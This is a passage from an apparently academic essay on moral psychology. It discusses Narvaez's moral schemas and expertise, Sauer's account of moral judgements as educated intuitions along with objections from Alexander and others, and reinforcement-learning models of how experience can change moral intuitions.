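Another doubt is that in both experiments the students wrote their trait lists shortly before the main task. Some of the effect in 2006 could come from having just written down words like "honest" or "selfish". I don't think this explains everything, since moral chronics had no clear advantage after the stories about helping. In the study by Tory Higgins and colleagues that introduced this method, participants came back a week later for what they thought was unrelated research. A similar gap would have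 made it easier to tell a lasting readiness from the effect of a recent reminder.

### Two uses of the word "schema"

Narvaez also worked on the Defining Issues Test, the questionnaire on which people rank considerations by importance, where "schema" means something different. By 1999 the test's designers, led by James Rest, had replaced Kohlberg's stages with three schemas. A person using the personal interest schema considers what those involved stand to gain or lose, and their ties to one another. The maintaining norms schema centres on laws and roles that apply to everyone. A person using the postconventional schema asks whether those laws serve ideals that the whole community could share and debate. In the dilemma about the stolen drug, the three schemas correspond roughly to asking whether a loving husband would steal, whether people should uphold the law, and what principles a fair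 law would rest on.

These are ways of reasoning about how a society should organise cooperation, and people taking the test can take as long as they like over their rankings. The schemas in the 2006 experiments concern what someone notices about another person within a few seconds. Most of Colby and Damon's interviewees reasoned conventionally but saw at once what they had to do, which suggests that quick moral perception does not always depend on advanced reasoning. But the two kinds of schema are at least partly related, since Narvaez had found in 1998 that the reasoning schemas of eighth-graders and college students affected which parts of a moral story they remembered correctly and which they made up.

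### Moral expertise

If moral perception depends on well-used schemas, becoming good at it should resemble becoming good at chess or surgery. Narvaez and Lapsley list several differences between experts and novices. Experts know more and organise their knowledge better. They notice things that novices miss, and they often see what to do without working through the options. They also work out what sort of problem they face before trying to solve it, whereas novices tend to start solving it immediately.

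The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus divided this progress into five stages, which they illustrated with driving. A novice follows fixed rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also responds to cues that are hard to put into a rule, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver picks a goal and decides what to pay attention to. A proficient driver sees at once that she is taking a bend too fast, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert eases off the accelerator without thinking. The Dreyfuses applied the same stages to ethics. A child might begin with the rule "never lie" and become an adult who knows what to say to a grieving friend without consulting any rule.

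Narvaez gives explicit theory a larger role in her version. She and Lapsley say that experts train in settings that reward the right responses, with mentors who give precise feedback. These experts learn the theory of their field while they develop intuitions, and they practise extensively, by some estimates for ten thousand hours. A trainee who learns why a decision was right should cope better with cases her teacher never covered. This is close to Sauer's later idea of an educated intuition.

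Narvaez turned the account into a teaching programme, Integrative Ethical Education, which grew out of a project with schools in Minnesota. The programme divides good character into 28 skills, seven each for noticing moral issues, judging them, staying motivated and carrying out a decision. Students learn each skill at four levels. A class learning to resolve conflicts might begin with many examples of quarrels and how they ended. The teacher would then draw attention to details, such as what each side wants. Next the students would practise the steps of settling a dispute while the teacher coached them, and finally use the skill in real disputes, in and out of school.

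The programme also tries to change the school itself. Narvaez and Lapsley complain that schools often reward children mainly for standing in line and keeping quiet, so children become good at those things. They want every adult in the building to model and coach the skills that the lessons teach. In this respect the programme resembles Kohlberg's just community schools, which Haidt admired.

### Where Haidt and Narvaez disagree

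Haidt and his colleagues later proposed that evolution gives children a "first draft" of morality, which rests on a small number of innate foundations, including concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *On Dual-Processing and Heuristic Approaches to Moral Cognition* (2008), Lapsley and Patrick Hill contrasted this with their own view by asking when in development automatic responses appear. Haidt held that they are largely present at the start and are then shaped by culture, while Lapsley and Narvaez held that they come at the end, after repeated experience, coaching and instruction.

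Lacewing thinks the two sides are closer than this suggests. Narvaez accepts that evolution prepares people for some moral responses, and traces them to brain systems for self-protection and for bonding with others. Haidt has accepted her criticism that his theory paid too little attention to how intuitions develop. Narvaez's account of schemas does not require a child to begin as a blank slate, and Haidt's theory needs some account of how a child's initial intuitions change.

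Haidt and Narvaez differ more over what counts as success. Haidt's moral expert is an ordinary adult who has absorbed the virtues of her culture. Narvaez reserves the term for a minority who can also imagine how a situation looks to other people and resolve the resulting conflicts between intuitions. Ruth's moral education may have been complete by Haidt's standard before her course on animal ethics, but by Narvaez's she still had to consider meat-eating from points of view her family had never taken.

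### Does teaching produce the difference?

The 2006 experiments compared students whose moral schemas already differed in accessibility, so the results give no evidence about what caused the difference. Narvaez and colleagues say that their account of parents' conversations is speculation for others to test.

Deborah Laible and Ross Thompson had already found evidence that fits it. In a 2002 study they watched mothers in conflict with their two-and-a-half-year-olds. Children whose mothers gave reasons and tried to settle the conflict tended to show better social and moral understanding six months later. But mothers may find it easier to explain things patiently to an easy-going child. Parents also pass on their genes, and Haidt points to twin studies which suggest that inherited temperament affects many attitudes.

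Researchers can address both problems by randomly assigning parents to training. Elaine Reese and Rhiannon Newcombe (2007) trained some mothers to talk about past events in more detail, and found that this improved young children's accounts of their memories, especially among children who were more self-aware at the start. Penny Van Bergen and colleagues (2009) trained mothers to discuss past feelings as well, and compared them with mothers who learned child-led play. Six months later, children in the first group knew more about what causes emotions. These trials support the early steps of the account, in which talk organises memory and teaches a child what to look for. They did not test whether the children later noticed moral issues automatically.

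The case for the school programme has a similar gap. Narvaez and Lapsley explain its methods at length but report no results, and their evidence that the methods work comes mainly from research on expertise in other fields. To show that the lessons educate intuitions, researchers would need to assign classes to the programme at random and then measure quick responses to unfamiliar stories, as in the task about Leroy. A questionnaire about kindness would not show this, because the non-chronics in the 2006 study could think about kindness well enough when asked.

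The comparison with other experts has a more basic difficulty. A chess player who misjudges a position usually loses, and soon finds out. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that people can develop trustworthy intuitions only where the environment is regular enough and they have a proper chance to learn its regularities. Without those conditions, long practice can make someone more confident without making her more accurate. Moral life often seems to lack them. Thomas may never tell Leroy how much he minded. Ruth's family ate steak for years, and they couldn't have learned from anything that happened at dinner that it was a mistake, if it was one.

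Narvaez and Lapsley answer that teachers should supply the missing feedback by building an environment that rewards good responses. This would help with many everyday skills, but students would learn whatever their teachers believe. Even kind, observant teachers who shared a prejudice could train students to apply it fluently.

Lacewing's partial solution is that many moral mistakes rest on mistakes about the situation, such as missing the harm an act will do or taking friendly advice as an insult. People can often discover these errors by asking the person concerned or seeing what happens next. Ruth's father could correct her if she thought her sister was crying about something else. Such feedback could make someone much better at seeing who is hurt and why. It helps less in deciding how much a cow's suffering should count against a good dinner, since two people may agree on every fact about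 the farm and still disagree about that.

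## Sauer's case that moral judgements are educated intuitions, 2012 to 2017

Haidt's critics had argued that past reasoning can shape present intuitions, and Lapsley and Narvaez had described how a child might acquire such intuitions at home. Hanno Sauer used both ideas to defend rationalism, the view that people's moral judgements rest on reasons. He set out his position in a 2012 article, argued for it in detail in his doctoral thesis, *Educated Intuitions* (2013), and expanded it into the book *Moral Judgments as Educated Intuitions* (2017). He accepts that people usually judge quickly and explain themselves later, but denies that their reasons therefore play no part in their judgements.

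### Reasons that come afterwards

Sauer accepts that people mostly reason about a moral question after they have reached a verdict. He rejects the separate claim that this reasoning is confabulated, meaning that the reasons people give had no part in producing their verdicts.

Suppose that years after her course, Ruth turns down a steak and someone asks her why. She says that cattle suffer on factory farms. Perhaps she thought of this reason only when asked. It could still be the true explanation, if learning about that suffering had made steak look wrong to her.

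Sauer claims that the reasons that justify a person's judgement also help explain why she holds it. He calls this the effectiveness thesis. It is a weaker claim than the rationalism Haidt attacked, in which a person weighs harms and rights like a judge before reaching a verdict. Sauer doubts that many rationalists would accept that description of their view, though he agrees that people overestimate how often they reason before they judge.

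### The hidden premise and the parity principle

Sauer identifies two further assumptions that Haidt needs to move from the claim that reasoning came after a judgement to the claim that reasons played no part in it. The first is that a judgement rests on reasons only if the person can say what they are, which dumbfounded students cannot do. The second is that it rests on reasons only if the person consciously considered them and doing so caused her judgement, a test that hardly any quick judgement could pass. Sauer argues that together these assumptions amount to the premise that an automatic process cannot be rational. If we accept that premise, evidence that moral judgements are automatic is already evidence that they are not rational, and no experiment on the reasons themselves is needed.

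Sauer thinks the premise is false of ordinary action. He describes cycling home from work on autopilot. He unlocks the bike, leaves the car park and steers without thinking about it, but he responds to small changes along the way and makes all these movements because he wants to get home. If someone asked why he took that route, he would give the reason after the fact, and it would be correct.

He proposes a parity principle in place of the premise. If we would call a process rational when a person carries it out consciously and with effort, we should not stop calling it rational just because practice has made it automatic. During her course, Ruth reasons slowly from the animal's suffering to the conclusion that she shouldn't eat it. If she later reacts to the same feature of the same kind of meal without going through the steps, Sauer sees no reason to think her response is less rational.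 Fine had similarly suggested in 2006 that some automatic judgements may reflect earlier moral reasoning.

The parity principle covers only responses that reasoning helped to form, and many moral reactions seem to have a different origin. Ferrin (2016), in *Intelligent Automaticity in Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, imagines a woman who asks her grandparents whether the war in Afghanistan is justified. Her grandfather says no and lists the lives and resources lost, while her grandmother says it's just wrong and can't explain why. Ferrin argues that conscious reflection isn't necessary for good moral judgement, because people can pick up good values without deliberating and then judge by them. If so, an intuition can be good without being educated in Sauer's sense, and Sauer needs to show both that our intuitions are often sound and that reasons formed them.

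Sauer answers that children hear more reasons than we might expect. He cites studies by Judith Smetana, who found that parents tend to mention order or the rule itself when a child breaks a convention, but ask her to think about how the other child feels when she hurts someone. She therefore learns both what to disapprove of and the reasons against it. Sauer thinks this also reconciles Kohlberg with Haidt. Kohlberg's stages could describe the kinds of reasons people take in as their social world grows from parents to friends and then to strangers, while Haidt describes how quickly people judge once they have taken in those reasons. But parents who give reasons also frown and raise their voices, so we cannot tell from Smetana's findings how much of the child's later reaction the reasons produced.

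Practice may also change what a response depends on. A cyclist who has moved house may find himself halfway to his old address, because the habit has outlasted the reason for it. Ruth's unease might likewise come to depend on how a steak looks, and persist when she knows the meat came from a laboratory. Sauer accepts that habits misfire in situations they were not formed for. He compares this to seagulls sitting on egg-shaped pieces of wood supplied by experimenters. The gulls are still incubating when the eggs are real. However, anyone can check which eggs are wooden, whereas people often disagree about which moral intuitions are misfires.

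### Two marks of a genuine reason

If a reason can influence a judgement years before the person makes it, it becomes hard to tell a true explanation from an invented one. The philosopher Bill Pollard had suggested that it might be enough for a person to tell a story in which her action fits her character and aims. Sauer rejects this, because people who confabulate can tell such stories too.

Sauer looks first at how the intuition came about. Someone who explains her verdict is not confabulating if the reasons she gives helped to form, maintain or correct the intuition behind it. To show that this isn't the whole answer, he imagines a man who used to think torture was sometimes right. The man now says it is always wrong because it violates people's dignity, but he changed his mind because he fell in love with a woman who strongly opposes torture. Sauer asks us to assume that torture is always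 wrong for the reason the man gives, so the man has a good reason for his view even though it isn't what changed his mind.

Sauer's second test is therefore whether the man would revise his verdict if his reason failed. If a friend persuades him that the argument from dignity doesn't work and he reconsiders, the argument must have been supporting his view by that point, even though it didn't produce it. If he instead keeps finding new arguments, his affection is probably still supporting his view. Sauer treats this as a matter of degree, since people differ in how stubbornly they defend a hopeless position. He also distinguishes confabulation from bias. A person who mentions only the considerations that favour her side is biased, but those considerations may be accurate and may really have moved her.

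The second mark is easier to test than the first, because an interviewer can refute a reason and see how the person responds, but cannot go back and observe the person's childhood. The interviewer must check, though, that the person accepts the refutation. The students in Royzman and colleagues' study seemed to be confabulating about Julie and Mark, but they still expected somebody to get hurt, so they did not think their reason had been refuted.

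The second mark also concerns verdicts more than intuitions. The man might give up his opposition to torture as soon as the argument failed and still feel the same immediate horror whenever he read about it. This would show that his conclusions depend on reasons, but not that reasons have educated his reaction.

### Education before the case

In Sauer's account, people can educate their intuitions ex ante by choosing the situations they enter. He supposes that many academics suspect a successful business career would change their characters for the worse, and one of them might avoid business for that reason. Sauer thinks such choices can succeed where information fails, because knowing that a reaction is unjustified is often not enough to get rid of it. People can also seek out experiences they expect to change them. Someone who wants to become a vegetarian may read about factory farming,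 and someone ashamed of a racial prejudice may make a point of spending time with people of that race. Sauer's most dramatic evidence, which Pizarro and Bloom had already cited, is Laurie Rudman's study of the course on racism.

Another method is to make a plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that", which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. In one of his studies, people planned to stay calm if they saw a frightening image, and then reacted to such images with less fear and disgust. Gollwitzer describes such plans as "instant habits", because the cue triggers the response without a further decision. Ruth could plan that if anyone offers her meat, she will picture the shed where the animal lived.

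These methods differ in what they do to an intuition. Avoidance may leave it unchanged, since an academic who stays out of business may be just as greedy as before but have fewer occasions to notice. Exposure and if-then plans can change the reaction itself, and a person may adopt them for good reasons, but they could work equally well for bad ones. A prison guard might successfully plan to stay calm whenever a prisoner screams. For a reaction to count as educated, the reasons behind the plan must still influence it after the plan has become a habit, so that the guard would start to feel alarm again if he came to see what he was doing. Studies in which people stay calm in front of a picture do not test whether reasons still have this influence.

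### Education after the first reaction

Sauer's account of ex post education relies on metacognition, the ability to observe and correct one's own thinking. His main example is research on prejudice by Margo Monteith and colleagues, which found that people can be good at noticing a gap between how they would respond to someone of another race and how they think they should. Someone who notices the gap can look back at what triggered the unwanted response and learn to treat it as a warning. The next time she meets that trigger, she slows down and stops herself before repeating the response.

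People can also correct for irrelevant influences on their judgements. On sunny or rainy days, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore asked people to rate their quality of life. When the researchers pointed out that the weather might be affecting the ratings, people adjusted for it. Sauer concedes that such corrections may be small, particularly when people don't know the strength or direction of an influence.

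Neither example yet shows an educated intuition, because both people could be overriding their reactions. A person who allows for the rain may feel as gloomy as she did before, and a person who stops herself at a warning sign may need to do so because the old response still occurs. Sauer argues that repetition turns override into education. A person who often corrects herself should come to do it with less effort, until reflection has changed the response. Sauer cites the psychologist Timothy Wilson, who argues that people often change their behaviour first and their feelings follow. He says that such habituation follows "almost inevitably" from repeated reflection.

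That seems too confident, because the correction might become automatic while the intuition stays the same. Someone who bites back a rude remark every day at work will probably get quicker at it, but she may not become any less irritated. Sauer himself mentions experiments in which reflection made people's judgements worse. When people analysed why they liked different brands of jam, their ratings moved further from those of experts.

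Reflection and conversation also teach people which reasons to give. Sauer uses this to explain moral dumbfounding. On his reading, students who mentioned inbreeding when they condemned Julie and Mark had learned that it normally counts against incest, and they cited it out of habit even though the story was written to rule it out. He thinks that Haidt's experiments test people in the middle of a longer process. An intuition prompts reflection, which alters the next intuition, which may prompt more reflection. Reasoning can look useless in any single round, where the intuition comes first, but Sauer argues that over many rounds it would guide people's intuitions.

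### Do more educated people have different intuitions?

Sauer found some of his evidence in a study by Haidt himself, *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993). The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, relatively rich Porto Alegre and poorer Recife. Half were adults aged 19 to 26 and half were children aged 10 to 12, and in each city the researchers compared people of high and low socioeconomic status. The high-status adults were all university students. The low-status adults had much less schooling, and included manual workers in Porto Alegre and people the researchers stopped outside a McDonald's in a poor part of Philadelphia.

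The adults heard five stories about acts meant to be offensive but harmless. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. For each group of 30 adults, the table shows the average percentage of stories that received the answer on the left.

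| Answer | Recife, low status | Recife, students | Porto Alegre, low status | Porto Alegre, students | Philadelphia, low status | Philadelphia, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act is wrong | 91 | 63 | 78 | 59 | 85 | 40 |
| It would be wrong in any country | 70 | 26 | 64 | 29 | 63 | 14 |
| Someone should stop or punish the person | 63 | 35 | 57 | 34 | 63 | 19 |
| Someone is harmed | 40 | 41 | 51 | 35 | 34 | 28 |
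| Seeing it would bother me | 61 | 50 | 63 | 44 | 73 | 65 |

Students were far less likely to condemn the acts, and they resembled students in the other country more than they resembled poorer people in their own city. Haidt has since said that judgements varied much more between classes than between Brazil and the United States. The groups did not differ reliably in how often they thought someone was harmed, so disagreement about the facts doesn't explain the result.

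The philosopher Neil Levy argued in 2007 that these figures show that moral intuitions can be educated, since people with more schooling were less likely to condemn victimless acts. Sauer agrees and calls this the only explanation. Haidt took the similarity between educated people in different cities as a sign that gut reactions vary with culture. Sauer thinks the opposite, that educated people in the three cities converged because their education had exposed them to similar reasons.

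There are other possible explanations, however. Haidt and colleagues used status to pick out two communities in each city, and they warned that such communities differ in dozens of ways. In Philadelphia, all the students were white and all the low-status adults were Black, and the two groups mostly belonged to different religions. In Porto Alegre, everyone interviewed was white and almost everyone was Catholic, but a large gap remained. Race or religious denomination therefore probably does not explain the whole difference, but wealth, family and the culture of universities might still contribute to it.

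The children's answers make selection a serious possibility. On the three stories that both groups of children in Philadelphia heard, the public school pupils said the act would be wrong in any country 71% of the time, compared with 31% for the private school pupils. The two groups were the same age and had presumably spent about as many years in class, so length of schooling can't explain the difference. The private school may have taught its pupils differently, or they may have learned to be permissive at home. If children like those at the private school are also more likely to go to university, students would condemn fewer harmless acts even if university had no effect on them.

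Other results suggest that university has some effect. Adults condemned the acts less often than children did, and the difference was larger in the high-status groups. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not follow the same people over time and the adults heard an extra story. Haidt and colleagues also cite some evidence that students' morality may broaden again when they leave their liberal campuses. If it does, students may have been following campus norms without acquiring a lasting new intuition.

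Even if education caused the whole difference in verdicts, it might not have changed people's intuitions. Students in Philadelphia said they would be bothered by 65% of the acts, slightly more than the 61% for low-status adults in Recife. But the students called only 40% of the acts wrong, while the adults in Recife called 91% wrong. Averaged over the three cities, low-status adults were 31 percentage points more likely than students to condemn an act, but only 13 points more likely to be bothered by it. Haidt and colleagues concluded that the permissive groups had often "decoupled" their feelings from their condemnation. On this view, students had learned a rule that disgust alone does not make an act wrong, and used it to set their reactions aside.

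This is awkward for Sauer, but it doesn't quite prove that the students were overriding a moral intuition. A person can be revolted by the man with the chicken without feeling, even briefly, that he did something immoral. Being bothered is at best a rough measure of moral intuition, and the researchers did not measure the students' first moral reactions separately from their considered answers.

Levy also says that dumbfounding is less common among people of higher status. The 1993 interviews give this only indirect support. When asked to explain their answers, low-status adults were more likely to just restate the rule, as in "because you're not supposed to cut up the flag". In Philadelphia they did so in 17% of their explanations, compared with 4% for students, who mostly talked about harm, rights or freedom. But the interviewers did not try to refute anyone's explanation, so they could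 not see who would keep their verdict after running out of reasons.

Sauer can call the students' answers better educated, rather than just different, only if he also accepts the moral claim that harmless acts are not wrong. Many people who think the dead deserve respect would reject that claim, and some of them have reasons for doing so.

### Alexander's objection

Joshua Alexander's review of the 2017 book questions the rest of the evidence in a similar way. Alexander agrees that if moral intuitions are educated, rationalism is compatible with everything Haidt found, but he doubts that Sauer has shown they can be educated. The direct evidence in the book comes from experiments by Joseph Paxton and colleagues and by Matthew Feinberg and colleagues, in which some people judged stories such as Julie and Mark's less harshly after reflecting. These people may have changed their minds while the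 story still struck them as wrong. Alexander compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length. He adds that Feinberg's group presented their own work as a study of how people overcome their intuitions.

Because few researchers had tested moral intuitions directly, Sauer also relied on studies of other quick responses, such as implicit bias. Alexander replies that these responses may not come from the same mental processes as moral intuitions. Hossein Dabbagh, who reviewed the book in 2018, similarly noted that Sauer pays little attention to what kind of mental state a moral intuition is. The evidence on implicit bias has also become weaker. Alexander cites later research in which only some methods reduced the bias, and the reductions disappeared within a few days.

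Alexander presents this as a gap in the evidence rather than proof that moral intuitions are fixed. The comparison with an illusion could mislead, because some quick reactions, such as the anger of Pizarro and Bloom's lecturer, change much more easily. But she had learned a new fact, and Sauer needs cases in which a moral reason changes the reaction while the facts stay the same.

### What is left if people only override their intuitions

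Sauer could answer that Alexander is looking at a single round of a long process. If intuitions change through repeated correction, we should expect people to override them at first, and an experiment that lasts an hour would miss what happens later. This defence is fair, but it means the same experiments can't be the theory's crucial evidence. It also commits Sauer to predicting that people who have overridden an intuition many times will have a weaker intuition, and will show this even when they are in a hurry.

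He could also point out that overriding an intuition is already a way of judging for reasons. If Ruth still finds the steak appealing but declines it because of an argument, the reason that justifies her verdict also explains it, so the effectiveness thesis would hold for judgements of this kind. Her judgement even passes the test of conscious reasoning that Sauer considers too strict. But Haidt had always allowed for such judgements and only thought they were rare. Sauer introduced educated intuitions to explain the far more numerous judgements that people make without stopping to think, and override can't explain those. If Ruth has only learned to override, she will probably eat the steak on an evening when she is tired or deep in conversation.

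A more ambitious defence gives reflection a supervisory role. Sauer cites Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine's suggestion that genuine moral judgements are those that a person regulates or endorses through reflection. She might rely on her intuitions most of the time but be ready to correct them when something seems wrong. Elsewhere in his thesis, Sauer adds that people are normally entitled to trust their moral intuitions until someone raises a legitimate challenge. Following the philosopher Michael Williams, he compares this to the presumption of innocence in court. Ruth can condemn a man for kicking a dog without first having an argument, provided that nobody has given her a good reason for doubt and she would listen if they did.

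This could make Ruth's judgement a responsible one even if reflection never alters her intuitions. But it does less to explain why she judges as she does, which was the subject of the effectiveness thesis. In Ruth's childhood home, nobody challenged "steak is fine" for years because everyone at the table had grown up with it. When someone does challenge it, she may have to rely on other intuitions to decide whether the challenge is a good one. If those are also just products of her upbringing, the intuitions she uses to supervise her reactions are no better educated than the reactions themselves.

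Sauer's later book *Moral Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2018) puts more weight on this supervision. He distinguishes intuition and analytic reasoning from a third element, the disposition to stop and think critically. Someone can reason skilfully but only to defend her first reaction, so she also needs the inclination to question it. Override fits this account, because a person who knows when to distrust an intuition can judge well without getting rid of it. But she would have to notice each time that there is something to question.

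## How repeated experience could change an automatic judgement

Sauer expects repeated reflection to change people's intuitions, but he needs to explain how. From about 2013, several psychologists and philosophers found a possible explanation in research on reinforcement learning, the study of how animals, people and machines learn from reward and punishment. They suggested that some moral intuitions depend on a stored estimate of how well a kind of act has turned out in the past. New experience can revise the estimate, usually a little at a time.

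### Values attached to actions

In a standard experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then feed it until it loses interest in food and put it back with the lever. Under some conditions it still presses. Pressing has brought food so often that the rat seems to value pressing in itself. Researchers call this model-free learning, because the rat doesn't need a model of what its actions lead to. With model-based learning, it would work out that pressing only brings more food, and so it wouldn't press.

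In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each proposed that people acquire some moral aversions through model-free learning. As Crockett explains in *Models of morality*, children who hit or push others are punished for it and see their victims cry, and adults warn them not to do it. Pushing a person therefore acquires a negative value, and the children later recoil from it without working out the consequences.

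Learning from repeated experience could explain a puzzle about trolley cases, in which people decide whether to kill one person to save five. In one case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and only the body of a large man on a footbridge would stop it. People are much more willing to drop him through a trapdoor by flipping a switch than to push him, although he dies either way. They may be more reluctant to push him because, in their experience, pushing people has usually had worse results than flipping switches.

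Cushman and colleagues found further evidence in 2012, when they asked people to simulate violent acts, such as firing a replica gun at an experimenter. Participants' blood vessels narrowed, a bodily sign of aversion, and did so more than when they watched someone else perform the same acts. The participants knew that nobody would be hurt, so the act itself seems to have bothered them.

Crockett thinks experience can retrain these learned values, but she distinguishes them from reflexes such as holding back when something horrible is about to happen. People can learn to expect different things to be horrible, but on her account the reflex itself is fixed. That would limit how much education could change an intuition.

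However, an aversion alone is not a moral intuition. Haidt and colleagues' students expected to be bothered by acts they didn't call wrong. The theory also predicts that, other things being equal, people with different histories of reward and punishment will judge differently, but its critics pointed out that there was little evidence for this.

### Learning from failed expectations and from examples

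The philosopher Peter Railton thinks that intuitions can come from a much more intelligent kind of learning. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he rejects the idea that feelings are just automatic responses to particular triggers. He imagines a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury despite her strong evidence. She can't fully explain why, but she drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Her feeling draws on years of experience with people.

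Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, argues that people learn about morality much as they learn about the physical world, by forming expectations and adjusting them when those expectations fail. They can therefore come to reject what their community taught them. He also describes research in which rats explore a maze and then, while they rest, the brain activity that represents routes through it starts up again, including activity for routes they have never taken.

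If people can learn from imagined situations too, reflection could change an intuition without any new experience. Crockett similarly suggests that model-based thinking could train model-free values through imagined trials. Ruth might change how she reacts to steak by repeatedly picturing the farm. This would give Sauer a mechanism for ex post education, although a rat's map of a maze is only indirect evidence for it.

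According to *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (Kusev, Martin and colleagues, 2025), the philosopher Shaun Nichols holds that children use other people's actions and their consequences as evidence about what a moral rule covers. Suppose that adults tell Ruth off for kicking a dog, pulling a cat's tail, throwing a stone at a pigeon and stamping on a snail. She might infer a narrow rule that forbids her to hurt animals, or a wider one that also forbids her to benefit when others hurt them.

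Suppose the wider rule forbids everything the narrow rule does, plus an equal number of other situations. If adults chose their examples at random from everything the wider rule forbids, all four would fall under the narrow rule only one time in sixteen. So if Ruth began by thinking the two rules equally likely, she should now think the narrow one sixteen times as likely as the wider one. Nobody has told her that eating meat is fine, but she has some evidence that the rule doesn't forbid it. A single scolding for eating a sausage could change her mind, because the narrow rule doesn't forbid that. A person may therefore revise a rule after one example, even if her quick reactions take longer to change.

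### Experiments with moral choices and their outcomes

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested whether different experiences lead to different moral choices. Across four experiments, 2,328 people worked through 13 realistic dilemmas. In each, they could follow a moral rule or break it because the benefits seemed to outweigh the costs, then saw the outcome before moving on. The researchers randomly assigned people either to a condition in which cost–benefit choices always turned out well and rule-following badly, or to one in which the reverse was true.

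In the first experiment, when cost–benefit choices turned out well, the share of people making them rose from 52% on the first dilemma to 68% on the last. When they turned out badly, it fell from 56% to 44%. In later experiments, the learning carried over to real donations, and even to a study that participants thought other researchers were running.

This is good evidence that experience can change moral choices, but the participants' intuitions may not have changed. Maier and colleagues concluded that many participants had learned how much to rely on rules or on cost–benefit reasoning in general, rather than the value of particular acts. Someone could learn to trust cost–benefit reasoning more, and so override her intuition more often, even if breaking a promise felt as wrong to her as before.

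In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) asked whether people learn to make moral choices by repeating what has worked or by thinking about why it worked. They gave 130 people the same dilemma 125 times. Each time, participants chose whether to send a runaway wagon carrying dangerous pathogens towards a city's reservoir or onto a closed track where a colleague was working. Either choice could end harmlessly, and 30% of the time a computer error sent the wagon in the direction they had not chosen.

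Suppose a participant chooses the reservoir, but the computer sends the wagon towards the colleague by mistake, and he escapes. Someone who repeats whatever came before a good result will choose the reservoir again, while someone who considers the cause will lean towards the other track because it turned out to be safe. When the computer worked properly, people repeated their choice 90% of the time after a good outcome and 87% after a bad one. After an error, they repeated it 89% of the time either way. This suggests that people used both kinds of learning, which roughly cancelled out after an error. The effects were small, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have learned only about this wagon or which key to press.

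### Why one reflection may leave an intuition nearly intact

Suppose that years after her course, steak looks wrong to Ruth before she has time to think. Sam now cooks her one grown from cells in a laboratory. She asks about it, satisfies herself that no animal suffered, and decides that eating it is fine. Her verdict has changed in a few minutes. Her intuition may take much longer, as a simple learning rule shows:

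new value = old value + rate × (feedback − old value)

These numbers are only an illustration. Ruth's quick reaction can range from −1 (clearly wrong) to +1 (clearly fine), and it starts at −0.8. Each dinner gives her mildly good feedback of +0.2, because she enjoys it and has no regrets afterwards. Her learning rate is 0.1, which means her reaction moves by a tenth of the gap between the feedback and what her reaction predicted. After the first dinner that gap is 1.0, so her reaction rises by 0.1, to −0.7. The steak still seems wrong to her, although she has already decided that it isn't.

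Each dinner closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After ten dinners her reaction is about −0.15, and after twenty it is about +0.08. Tahmasebi and colleagues used a rule of this form to model their participants' choices, but nobody knows the right rate for a moral intuition. Someone might learn a great deal at once from a shocking experience.

The psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) argues in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* that people may form an intuition through flexible learning over many years, but at the moment of decision they can only ignore or override it, not make it disappear.

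The example also suggests that Sauer's claim that repeated correction changes an intuition is more plausible when the correction exposes the person to new feedback. If Ruth eats the steak despite her reaction, she gets feedback that can weaken it. If she politely declines every time, she learns nothing new about such dinners, and her reaction may stay at −0.8 for years.

Habits seem to form along a similar curve. In 2010, Phillippa Lally and colleagues at University College London asked 96 volunteers to repeat a simple new behaviour, such as eating a piece of fruit with lunch, daily for 12 weeks and regularly rate how automatic it felt. The ratings typically rose steeply at first and then levelled off. For the 39 people whose ratings fitted this curve well, the median time to get 95% of the way to the plateau was 66 days. Individual estimates ranged from 18 to 254 days, with the longest projected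 beyond the end of the study.

The curve fitted well for fewer than half of the 82 people with enough data, so it is only a rough guide even to habits like eating fruit. Lally's volunteers were also rating their own behaviour rather than their moral judgements, and a person can refuse steak automatically without any sense that eating it is wrong.

### What supplies the feedback in morality

According to Greene, good intuitions require a representative set of cases to learn from and feedback that matches what we value. Moral outcomes often provide neither, because people may never hear about the harm they cause, and a reckless act can turn out well by luck. Maier and colleagues decided in advance which choices would succeed, yet 61% of their participants said the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had chosen correctly.

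Other people's approval comes more reliably, but it may reward the wrong thing. Suppose a boy feels uneasy when his friends mock a classmate's accent, and his reaction to joining in starts at −0.8. Each time he joins in, they laugh, which he experiences as feedback of +0.2. After twenty jokes, his reaction is about +0.08. He has come to find mockery acceptable through the same process that rid Ruth of an outdated reaction. If his friends had objected, that process could have strengthened his unease.

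Kusev and colleagues showed that people readily learn an arbitrary rule from such feedback. In their first experiment, 130 participants imagined that kidnappers would let them save one of two groups of hostages. The groups were the same size, and each appeared as silhouettes inside the dots on a die. Over 30 trials, the researchers told some participants that it was "correct" to save the group on the die with more dots, and told others to save the group on the die with fewer. Both sets of participants learned their rule far better than chance, and kept using it in 20 further trials without feedback. In a second experiment, people tended to abandon the rule when following it would have saved fewer hostages. Participants may have treated the rule as part of a game, but approval does seem to teach a bad rule more easily when people can't see the harm it does.

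Greene warns that in public controversies such training may only strengthen each side's existing reactions. Approval can also produce a sensible reaction for a reason unrelated to what makes it sensible. Sauer recounts the historian Norbert Elias's argument that Europeans came to dislike sharing bowls and spitting under the table because these habits were considered impolite, long before they knew about germs. The new feelings happened to protect their health.

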